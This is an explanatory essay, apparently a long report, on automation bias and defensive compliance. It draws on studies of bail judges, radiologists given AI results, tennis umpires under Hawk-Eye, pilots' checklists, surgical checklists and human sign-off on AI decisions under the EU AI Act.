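The checklist stayed the same, and the recommendation followed automatically from the risk level. A judge who already knew that someone's risk was moderate learned nothing new about them from the law's recommendation of release. If judges used recommendations only as information about risk, the law should not have affected their decisions.

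It made a large difference. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk people without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk people, which changed little. Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases and leave out offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests, since that change could have altered who came before the judges.

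People at moderate and high risk differ in many ways, so Albright also compared people just below and just above the cut-off between them. A score of 13 meant moderate risk and a score of 14 meant high risk, although people with these scores were nearly alike. After the law, being just below the cut-off raised a person's chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Part of that gap came from the labels themselves, and people just above the cut-off were also more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

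The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have started hearing it at the same time as the recommendation. Albright estimated how often judges were already using the risk level by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16% of people just above the cut-off got lenient bail, this is an increase of roughly 30–40%.

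Judges also became more lenient towards people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. The share released without money bail rose from 66% to about 81%, even though judges could tell without a label that these people were low-risk.

Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge keeps a harmless person in jail, because nobody can know how that person would have behaved outside. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

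This differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty, because the recommendation protects people who follow it instead of punishing those who don't. If an all-clear reduced the radiologist's personal loss for a missed bleed from 9 to 4, the threshold for another scan would rise from 10% to 20%, much as it does with a penalty for ordering needless scans.

It's unclear whether the judges' decisions became more defensive. If they had been setting money bail mainly to protect themselves, the new law may have freed them to do what they already thought right. But if a judge considered someone dangerous and released them because the law provided an excuse, that decision was defensive. The court records show how many people judges released on each side of the cut-off, but not the judges' reasons.

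Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected, and the comparison rules out only the possibility that they were responding to information about risk. They may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature, because the law persuaded them that jailing people before trial does more harm than they had thought, or because departing from it took the small effort of giving a two-word reason. The recommendation came from elected lawmakers, who chose the cut-off themselves, and the tool was a simple points checklist. A recommendation from a software company might carry less authority and protect judges less from blame.

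Evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion but is less precise. Albright cites a study by David Hausman in which US immigration officials released half as many people after their risk tool stopped recommending release, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. There are also anecdotes about the consequences of ignoring a risk assessment. After someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the person's risk assessment.

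### Radiologists and the AI result on file

Some of the researchers behind the mock-jury studies had already tried to change the fear of blame directly in a 2023 experiment. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they received results that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from an AI program. Twelve of the 90 results were deliberately wrong, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers.

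In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. In another, they said that the results would be deleted. In the last, the results would stay on file and the program also drew a box around any area it found suspicious. The researchers left one radiologist out of the analysis for doubting the cover story and not noticing whether the results were kept or deleted. The other five made these errors on the 12 X-rays for which the AI was wrong:

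| Session | Ordered a needless CT (8 false alarms) | Failed to order a CT (4 missed cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The radiologists agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when the result would stay on file, as we would expect if contradicting the AI carried a penalty. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms (80.5% versus 86.0%, p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13).

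The sample was very small. Five radiologists each read eight X-rays per session, making 40 decisions, so the significant difference amounts to about two decisions. The difference in missed cancers is about one decision out of 20. A single unusually nervous or confident radiologist could have produced either result.

Even if the effect is real, it is much smaller than the AI's overall influence. Wrong AI results raised the rate of needless CT scans from 51.4% to 80.5% even when they would be deleted, and keeping them on file added another 5.5 points. For missed cancers, adding a box reduced errors more than deleting the results did, although a box doesn't remove the record. Most of the radiologists' agreement with the AI's mistakes therefore seems to have had little to do with whether the results were kept. They may have trusted the tool because the researchers had described it as fairly accurate.

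The researchers think radiologists see agreeing with an AI's recorded result as safer if there is a lawsuit. But these radiologists knew they were taking part in research and that no patient could sue them. In every session, they also believed the researchers would compare their performance with their colleagues', so they still expected some scrutiny when the AI's results were deleted. They may also have assumed that a result going into a patient's file was more official, and so more likely to be right. A real patient file might create much more fear than this one did, but no published study appears to have repeated the comparison in a working hospital.

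### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Blame can also affect people when an AI checks their decisions afterwards. Hawk-Eye uses cameras around a tennis court to work out where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. In March 2006, a leading professional tournament let players challenge an umpire's line call for the first time. If Hawk-Eye's result differed from the umpire's call, it replaced the call and appeared on a large screen in front of the crowd. Umpires never saw the result before making a call, so they could not follow or overrule it and could only change which mistakes they were more likely to make.

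*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's singles tennis matches from tournaments without challenges with 589 from tournaments that allowed them. Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball bounced in all these matches, so the researchers could tell which calls were wrong.

Under Hawk-Eye review, umpires made 8% fewer errors on balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. This drop of about one percentage point, from 14%, was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between points and matches. Umpires made 34% more errors, an increase of 8.5 percentage points, on balls that landed less than 20 mm outside the line, and fewer errors on balls that landed just inside it. Both changes occurred because umpires had begun to call more of the closest balls "in". They called 49% of balls within 20 mm of the line on either side "in",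 up from 42.8%.

The two mistakes have different consequences when a player challenges the call. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, Hawk-Eye corrects the call and the challenger wins the point. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play has already stopped and cannot resume from the same position. The umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, and one of the players is often furious. Almog and colleagues think that umpires shifted towards wrongly calling balls in because that mistake is less embarrassing.

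However, an umpire who cared only about a fair result might have done the same. Before review, wrong calls could not be corrected. Afterwards, a challenge could fully correct a wrong "in" call but not always a wrong "out" call, which is a good reason to call doubtful balls in. Such an umpire would worry less than before about wrong "in" calls, but would not worry more about wrong "out" calls.

Almog and colleagues estimated how much umpires minded each type of mistake by fitting a model of attention to their calls. The estimates suggest that umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls once Hawk-Eye could overrule them, while their concern about wrong "in" calls stayed about the same. This fits embarrassment at being overruled better than concern for fairness alone. But the researchers did not observe embarrassment directly. They inferred the 37% from the pattern of errors, assuming, among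 other things, that review did not change how hard it was to see the ball.

Some simpler explanations seem unlikely. An official who helped introduce the system said that nobody told umpires to call more balls in. The tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during this period. Television viewers could already see Hawk-Eye's verdicts before players could challenge calls, so public exposure of mistakes was not entirely new. The shift took more than a year to develop fully, which suggests umpires learned from experience which mistakes caused trouble.

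The shift was clear only in the early rounds of tournaments, which tend to have less skilled umpires. McLaughlin and Spiess predict a similar pattern among people who receive recommendations, because those with less experience or information are unsure more often, and a penalty can change their decision when they are unsure. Skill probably mattered more than the stakes, because Almog and colleagues did not find the same contrast between major and minor tournaments.

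Umpires also responded differently to different shots. They made 22.9% more errors on serves that landed within 20 mm of a line, but 17% fewer on other shots within 100 mm. Umpires know roughly when and where a serve will land and were probably already watching as closely as they could, so they may have changed only which way they called doubtful serves. On slower and less predictable shots, they could improve by paying more attention. The prospect of correction by an AI can therefore make people both more careful and more self-protective, depending on how much they can improve at the task.

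Tennis players were better off overall with Hawk-Eye. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024), Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, said final decisions were "way better" than before because Hawk-Eye corrected many of the umpires' mistakes. A hospital could count on the same benefit from an AI that reviewed scans after the radiologist had signed them off only if its warnings arrived in time to treat the patient.

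It is also unclear whether the umpires were aware of what they were doing. Kellogg Insight describes them as reacting to new pressures "consciously or not". Calling a ball in to avoid an argument, despite thinking it was out, is a defensive decision, but an umpire who has gradually come to see doubtful balls as in would make the same calls without being defensive.

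## When checklists and sign-offs replace judgement

Hospitals, airlines and regulators often try to prevent careless decisions by requiring people to do a check and record it. People who fear blame can later use the record to defend themselves. If it protects them even when they didn't look carefully, they may end up filling it in without checking properly.

### How a check turns into proof of checking

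Suppose that after the missed bleed, the hospital adds a box to its reporting software labelled "I have reviewed this scan independently of the AI result", which radiologists must tick to file a report. The hospital wants them to look carefully at every unflagged scan, but the head of department, the insurer and the court can see only the tick. On a busy night, a radiologist could skim a scan, tick the box and probably face no trouble. Every filed report has a tick, whether the radiologist spent five minutes on the scan or ten seconds.

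If the radiologist fully read 60 scans out of 100 and ticked the box only for those, the head of department would know which 40 needed another look. If the radiologist ticks the box for all 100, the head of department can't tell which were fully read, and may stop looking for other signs of trouble because the records seem to be in order.

Ticking the box can still benefit the radiologist. Suppose one scan in 200 contains a bleed that a quick look would miss, and every miss leads to an investigation. The investigation costs the radiologist 1,000 if they can't show that they reviewed the scan and 300 if they can. Ticking the box then saves them an average of 3.5 per scan (0.005 × 700) for almost no effort. This saving doesn't depend on the chance that a review would find an error, so the radiologist gains from ticking the box even if reviewing is useless.

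The tick can also weaken the selfish reason for reading the scan properly. If a full reading would catch 60% of those bleeds, it is worth 3.0 to a radiologist who has no box to tick (0.005 × 0.6 × 1,000) but only 0.9 to one who has ticked it (0.005 × 0.6 × 300). If the effort of a full reading equals a loss of 2, the radiologist reads properly without the box and skims with it.

These numbers are invented, and most doctors care about their patients as well as about investigations. The example also assumes that investigators accept the tick as proof. They might, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice. But if investigators could see how long each scan had been open, a tick after ten seconds would not protect the doctor.

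### Pilots who answered without looking

Airline pilots usually set the controls from memory before using a checklist to verify them. One pilot reads out each item, and the other should look at the control and reply with its setting while the first confirms it. This gives the crew two more chances to catch a mistake, because they look at each control again and a second pilot checks it.

A crew can recite a whole checklist without checking the controls or verifying the replies. *Cockpit Checklists*, a 1993 article by Degani and Wiener, describes observations of 42 crews on 72 flights at a US airline. Pilots often gave the correct reply as soon as they heard an item, without checking the control, especially when they were busy with an approach to landing. In some cockpits, the pilot reading the list never looked up to see whether the reply was true. At night, some pilots took the card out but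 didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card, left it where it was and recited the list from memory.

The crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 at Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988 shows that a correct checklist reply can be misleading. The crew had not extended the flaps for take-off. The cockpit voice recorder captured the second officer calling "flaps" and the first officer giving the correct answer, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", less than a second later. Investigators noted that this left little time to make the check that the answer implied. Someone reading a transcript without timings would have concluded that the crew had checked the flaps.

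Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as correct and replied accordingly. Pressure to leave on time also encouraged crews to rush. Degani and Wiener do not suggest that these pilots were protecting themselves. Several pilots said they ran through a private list from memory just before take-off, in case the crew had done the official checklist badly, so they were still using their judgement, but the airline could not see it.

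For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted 899 departures from written procedures, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists. In 43 cases, a pilot replied without looking, replied before looking or called a setting correct when it was wrong. In 17, a pilot recited the checklist from memory. In another 48, the crew skipped the initial set-up and used the checklist as a list of instructions, which left them without a separate check.

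These numbers are less alarming given how many chances crews had to make a mistake. One airline's checklists contained 197 calls and replies, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews departed from procedure in well under 1% of opportunities. On the 31 flights where they examined the consequences, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. A pilot who replies without looking will therefore nearly always see no harm from it, and has little reason to notice the habit.

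Other people rarely noticed when a pilot left out a required verification, or rarely said so. Crews and others, such as air traffic controllers, corrected only one of 113 such omissions and 18% of all deviations. Captains who were monitoring corrected 28% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers corrected 12% of the captain's. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations or been reluctant to challenge a superior.

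One of the most common lapses by flight crews involves the "1,000 feet to go" call, which a pilot should make before an automatic chime sounds as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this call about a third of the time, and often a pilot made it only after hearing the chime. The call then provides no independent check on the automation. If someone has set the automation wrongly, the chime may never sound, and a pilot who waits for it may say nothing. Similarly, a radiologist who looks carefully only at scans flagged by AI provides no independent check on the scans it didn't flag.

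Berman had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and could not reliably tell a slip from a deliberate shortcut. He and Dismukes therefore explain the deviations mainly by habit, memory and time pressure. They also warn that if an airline's management forbids any departure from procedure while pressing pilots hard to be punctual, pilots are likely to conclude that the procedures are "pro forma".

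Better wording may help a little. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots reply with the actual value on the instrument, such as "30.10" for an altimeter, because "checked" is too easy to say without looking. But the first officer on Flight 1141 did give values. Saying a value that is the same on most flights can become as automatic as saying "checked", so the advice should work best for readings that change.

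### Surgical checklists and the Ontario study

In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that surgical complications and deaths both fell by more than a third after eight hospitals around the world introduced a World Health Organization checklist for operating theatres. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity, introducing team members by name and making sure the patient has had any antibiotics they need. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the report.

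Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, starting in July 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. Their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were very different from the earlier ones:

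| Study and outcome | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Haynes and colleagues, deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Urbach and colleagues, deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study covered more than 200,000 operations, so it could have detected an effect as large as the original one. Its estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, but not with a fall of nearly half. Most patients had low-risk operations without staying in hospital, but deaths did not fall significantly among those who stayed either (1.71% before and 1.58% after). No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

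The hospitals reported province-wide compliance with the checklist of 92% in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist.

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert, did not believe those figures. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial in which Leape argued that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". Leape wrote that some surgeons everywhere resist checklists, and that whoever has to fill in the form will make sure every box is ticked. About 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had adopted a standard one unchanged, which Leape took as a sign that teams had not worked together to adapt it. In The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t*, the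 surgeon Atul Gawande compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knew whether the patients had taken the drug.

Urbach and colleagues answered their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They complained that few people had considered that the checklist itself might be less effective than the early studies suggested. The benefit first reported was larger than the combined benefit of the checklist's parts, and North American hospitals had been doing many of those things for years. Studies that compare patients before and after a change can also mislead. Surgical teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, so a study that counts only patients with a completed checklist leaves out many of those most likely to die. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, but it counted patients whether or not the team had completed the checklist.

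Leape's explanation is plausible, but it could excuse any disappointing result unless someone measured what teams did. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* did this by comparing video of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room with the patients' electronic records. According to the records, teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed 47%. Teams carried out the first two of the checklist's three stages in every operation and the last in 80%, so the records were mostly right that a checklist had taken place, but they greatly overstated how much of it teams had done.

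Hospitals can also mistake the presence of a form for a completed check. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, another study of gynaecological surgery, found the form in the patient's chart in 93% of cases but complete in only 22%. A hospital that counted forms would have reported high compliance, although anyone who opened the charts could have seen the blanks.

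Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. Among those patients, the odds of death were less than half what they had been before the hospital introduced it, while patients whose teams completed only part of it did no better than before. This seems to support Leape, but the difference may be mostly because some patients were too ill for their teams to stop and go through the list.

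Nobody filmed the Ontario operations, so the dispute remains open. Both sides could be partly right if the checklist has a modest benefit and poor use reduced it. The ministry's compliance figures could not have settled it, because hospitals reported nearly the same rates whether their results had improved, worsened or stayed the same. Public reporting also gave hospitals a reason to keep those figures high, although neither study measured whether staff ticked boxes out of fear.

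### Safety clutter

A check that has lost its purpose can survive for years. In 2018, Drew Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work safer. Clutter takes time from useful work and makes people cynical. It also encourages what Rae and colleagues call "surface compliance", where people satisfy the visible part of a requirement, much as in checklist compliance.

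Unnecessary requirements can build up in three ways. Organisations duplicate a requirement, for example by having the radiologist confirm the same patient's identity on two forms. They generalise it, as when a hospital extends a rule for head scans to ankle X-rays. Or they over-specify it, by prescribing every small step of a task to people who already know how to do it. In each case, adding a requirement is easier than removing one.

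More recent research on construction found the same imbalance (reported in *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, Australian Institute of Health and Safety, 2026). After serious accidents, companies often introduced broad requirements that also covered work without the relevant risk. Some practices rested on mistaken assumptions, such as the belief that the overall injury rate reliably indicates the risk of serious injury. Others were no longer needed. One safety coordinator described a generic, outdated policy that "does not match what we actually do now".

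Fear of blame probably helps keep such rules in place. A manager who deletes a requirement may have to defend that decision after the next accident, but will seldom have to explain the hours wasted by keeping a useless one. The same incentive can lead a doctor to order a needless scan.

Extra items can also weaken the checks that matter. Some aircraft had 76 items on the engine-start checklist, and Degani and Wiener warn that pilots may rush a long list or not use it. They also think that crews take an item less seriously if they have to check it several times. Even so, they would repeat a few items, such as the flaps, where a single omission could cause a crash. A hospital faces the same choice when it decides whether the radiologist should confirm every AI result or only those where a mistake would be dangerous.

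It is often hard to prove that a particular step is clutter. A check against a rare disaster could catch nothing for years, so workers may find it pointless even when it is needed. Their complaint is more convincing when the danger doesn't exist, or when the rule describes work that nobody does any more.

### Human sign-off on AI decisions

Many organisations that use AI for important decisions require a person to approve its output. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they have two serious flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. Second, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer complaints that a tool is inaccurate or biased by pointing out that a person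 makes the final decision. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the developer can blame that person.

In this account, a sign-off can protect an organisation just as a tick protects a radiologist. Green therefore proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would have a chance to review the agency's case.

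Many experiments on automation bias support Green's first point, but imperfect oversight can still help. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment, for instance, did better than the failing tool would have done alone. The second point is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight. It could also be true even where some oversight is good, because an agency could use the same promise to defend a tool whether its reviewers catch a third of its errors or none.

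In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct discriminatory AI advice. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

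The participants worked in the relevant professions, which makes the result more worrying than it would be with students. But discrimination is difficult to spot in a single recommendation. A bank may have a good reason to reject one woman's application, and an overseer who sees cases one at a time may lack the information to notice a problem that appears only when many similar applications from women and men are compared. In later interviews, participants also tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many participants missed the discrimination and how many saw a reason to object but went along. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

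The European Union has put human oversight into law in Article 14 of its AI Act, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It places its main duty on the companies that provide these systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
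- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks matter because a second crew member helped little in Skitka's flight simulations. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

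None of this applies yet, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by certain other EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The radiologist's tool would normally fall into this second group because it is a medical device.

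The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Standards still in preparation may therefore determine what companies have to show about oversight. If these require only training records and a working override button, a company could comply without testing whether its overseers catch errors, and the Act would produce the same kind of evidence that the Ontario ministry collected.

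### Self-protection, lack of time and lack of information

A radiologist's signature on an AI result may not show that they agree with it. To avoid blame, one radiologist confirms a flag they believe is wrong, and the signature hides their judgement. Another has a minute for each scan and cannot open the patient's earlier images. They sign because that is the only way to get through the list, and may not have formed an opinion. A person who approves hundreds of an AI agent's requests in a day may be in the second radiologist's position.

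The hospital would see identical records from the self-protective radiologist and the rushed one. It could learn more by asking each of them privately, before they sign, what they think the scan shows and why. The self-protective radiologist should be able to explain an opinion that differs from the report they go on to sign, while the rushed one may have little to say. This would work only if the radiologists trusted the hospital to keep their answers private, since a frightened person would otherwise give the defensible answer here too.

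The hospital could also change one condition at a time. More time and access to the earlier images should help the rushed radiologist find and reject more wrong results, but should make little difference to one who knows a flag is wrong and is afraid to say so. A credible promise not to punish reasonable overrides should help the frightened radiologist and make little difference to the rushed one. If neither change helped, the cause might be habit or misplaced trust, as it probably was for many of the pilots who answered without looking.

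The two causes can also combine. A radiologist who had no time to read a scan properly has good reason to fear questions about it, and so to tick the box. The hospital's software makes this worse if radiologists can't file a report without stating that the review took place. The radiologist must then either delay a patient's treatment or sign a false statement. If they sign, the record is the same whether they ran out of time or never intended to look.

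## Telling the two patterns apart, and what accountability does to each

Suppose an AI tool flags a bleed that isn't there, and three radiologists each report it. The first was in a hurry and barely looked at the scan. The second studied it and saw no bleed, but trusted the tool and concluded it must have picked up something subtle. The third was confident the tool was wrong but was afraid to have an override on record. The hospital receives the same wrong report from all three. If it then holds radiologists more closely to account, the hurried radiologist may start to look properly, but the frightened one will have another reason to agree with the tool.

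### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) draws a distinction that separates the hurried radiologist from the other two. In weak automation bias, a person follows an automated cue, or takes the absence of one as reassurance, without checking contrary evidence that is within easy reach. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway. Both definitions assume that the person had a fair chance to use the evidence. An error caused by an unreasonable workload would not necessarily count as automation bias, so a radiologist with only a minute for each scan might not be biased at all.

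They associate weak bias with negligence and strong bias with epistemic deference, which means giving the machine's output more authority than one's own evidence. They object to deference because it interferes with people's autonomy and their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high.

"Deference" describes the trusting radiologist well, but the definition of strong bias also covers a frightened radiologist who sees the same evidence and accepts the flag without ever believing the tool. The definition concerns what people do after seeing the evidence, whatever their reason. An observer who watches a doctor examine the right part of a scan and then accept a wrong flag can therefore identify strong bias, but can't tell from this why the doctor accepted the flag.

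Real cases are often harder to classify. In a 1992 flight simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but the percentages don't show whether the pilots overlooked those indicators or saw and dismissed them.

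During the 2003 Iraq war, crews operating the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews followed the system's automated threat classification even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. This looks like strong automation bias, but a crew that doubted the system might also have fired because letting a real missile through seemed worse, which is a different motive from deference or avoiding blame.

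In Skitka's flight simulations, weak bias seems the more likely explanation. Students with an automated aid followed its wrong instructions in 3.92 out of six cases on average, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right. They thought that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time on average, so they underrated it, since the true figure was 94%. Many probably acted on the instruction without looking at the gauge.

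Which kind of bias occurs may depend on how easy the evidence is to see. Jovchevski and colleagues note that participants in early work by Skitka's group had easy access to all the relevant information. Those who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow wrong advice. In a later experiment, the same belief was only weakly related to following wrong advice. Skitka's group concluded that vigilance matters more when information is harder to obtain. If so, the greater risk is deference when the scan and the flag are on the same screen, and failing to look when the radiologist has to open the patient's earlier scans in another program.

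### Signs of each pattern

The hurried radiologist and the trusting one both over-rely on the tool because they think it is right, while the frightened one complies defensively. The table compares the three, but most of its entries are predictions, and researchers have tested only a few of them.

| Sign | Over-reliance without proper checking | Over-reliance through deference | Defensive compliance |
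|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence | Not opened, or not taken in | Seen and discounted | Seen and believed |
| Private belief | The AI is probably right | The AI is right despite the evidence | Another choice would be better |
| Time spent | Usually short | May be long | May be long |
| Direction of error | Follows both false alarms and misses | Follows both false alarms and misses | Leans towards the choice that is easier to defend |
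| Higher stakes for the patient | Checks more if there is time | Checks more but may still defer | Overrules the AI more, unless blame rises too |
| Being observed | Checks more | Changes little | Does what the observer seems to want |
| Records being kept | Checks more if the record shows checking | Changes little | Agrees more if the record shows overrides |

Knowing what the person privately believed would usually distinguish the two patterns, but this is difficult to find out afterwards. Pilots in the glass-cockpit study often "remembered" expected cues that had not been there, so asking people later what they saw can make a poor check sound like a good one. The time spent checking is also an unreliable sign of how well someone checked. Students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had inspected them spent about as long on each image as students working alone, but found fewer defects.

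The direction of errors is most useful for telling defensive compliance from over-reliance when one mistake attracts more blame than the other. A radiologist who trusts the tool's flags and all-clears equally should follow both equally readily. One who fears a lawsuit should follow wrong flags more readily than wrong all-clears, because few patients sue over a needless scan. But a conscientious doctor would also rather order a needless scan than miss a bleed. To show that blame causes the difference, researchers would have to compare decisions on the same cases with and without the threat of blame.

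The entry on higher stakes follows from McLaughlin and Spiess's model. In the earlier example, fear of contradicting a flag lowered the threshold for another scan from 10% to 5%. If the harm from both kinds of mistake doubled and the radiologist's personal penalty stayed the same, the threshold would rise to about 7%, closer to the correct 10%. In practice, more serious harm usually also brings more blame, which could cancel the improvement.

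The evidence on the effect of keeping records is thin. It comes from five radiologists, who agreed slightly more often with wrong AI results when they believed those results would stay on file.

People can also move from one pattern to the other. A doctor who has agreed with a tool for years to stay out of trouble may come to believe that it is usually right. By then the doctor would honestly report trusting it, and would not report fear if asked.

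### Unsafe advice in intensive care

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports how doctors responded when an AI's advice was plainly dangerous. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors worked one at a time in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They examined each patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Then they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and could revise their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to start automatically.

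The researchers had invented all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts doctors who did not stop the treatment but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the unsafe recommendation. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital with no senior doctor free at night. At that rate, doctors deciding by themselves would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

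Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data on where 19 of the doctors looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI's screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, such as a list of the patient data that had influenced the AI most. These drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one.

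The doctors rated the explanations as useful, with an average score of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But Nagendran and colleagues found no relationship between how useful a doctor said an explanation was and how much the doctor had looked at it. This is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how they checked an AI.

The doctors also did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, because they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they knew enough to see that the advice was odd. A doctor who accepted it anyway was closer to strong bias than to weak bias. The study doesn't show whether such doctors deferred to the AI, feared contradicting it or thought the dose reasonable. Doctors' own starting doses varied widely, and nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with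 sepsis.

Stopping a recommendation is also different from being unaffected by it. The researchers measured the AI's influence on each dose as follows:

Influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

The influence score measures how far a doctor moved towards the recommended dose, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. A doctor who first chose 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 500 ml and settled on 200 ml would score 100/400, or 0.25. Doctors stopped unsafe recommendations far more often than safe ones, but their influence scores did not differ significantly between the two. Some doctors may have recognised a dose as dangerous and still moved part of the way towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion.

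In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's decision. Two junior doctors switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to allowing it, although the patient's condition had not changed. The script mentioned the technology's benefits and limits as well as legal questions, so they may have come to trust the AI more or become more worried about opposing it.

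These doctors resisted bad advice much better than those in the heart-sound experiment. But they faced more obvious errors, had no deadline, and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. Neither experiment exposed doctors to lawsuits or complaints, so they provide little evidence about self-protection.

### Scoring over-reliance from three answers

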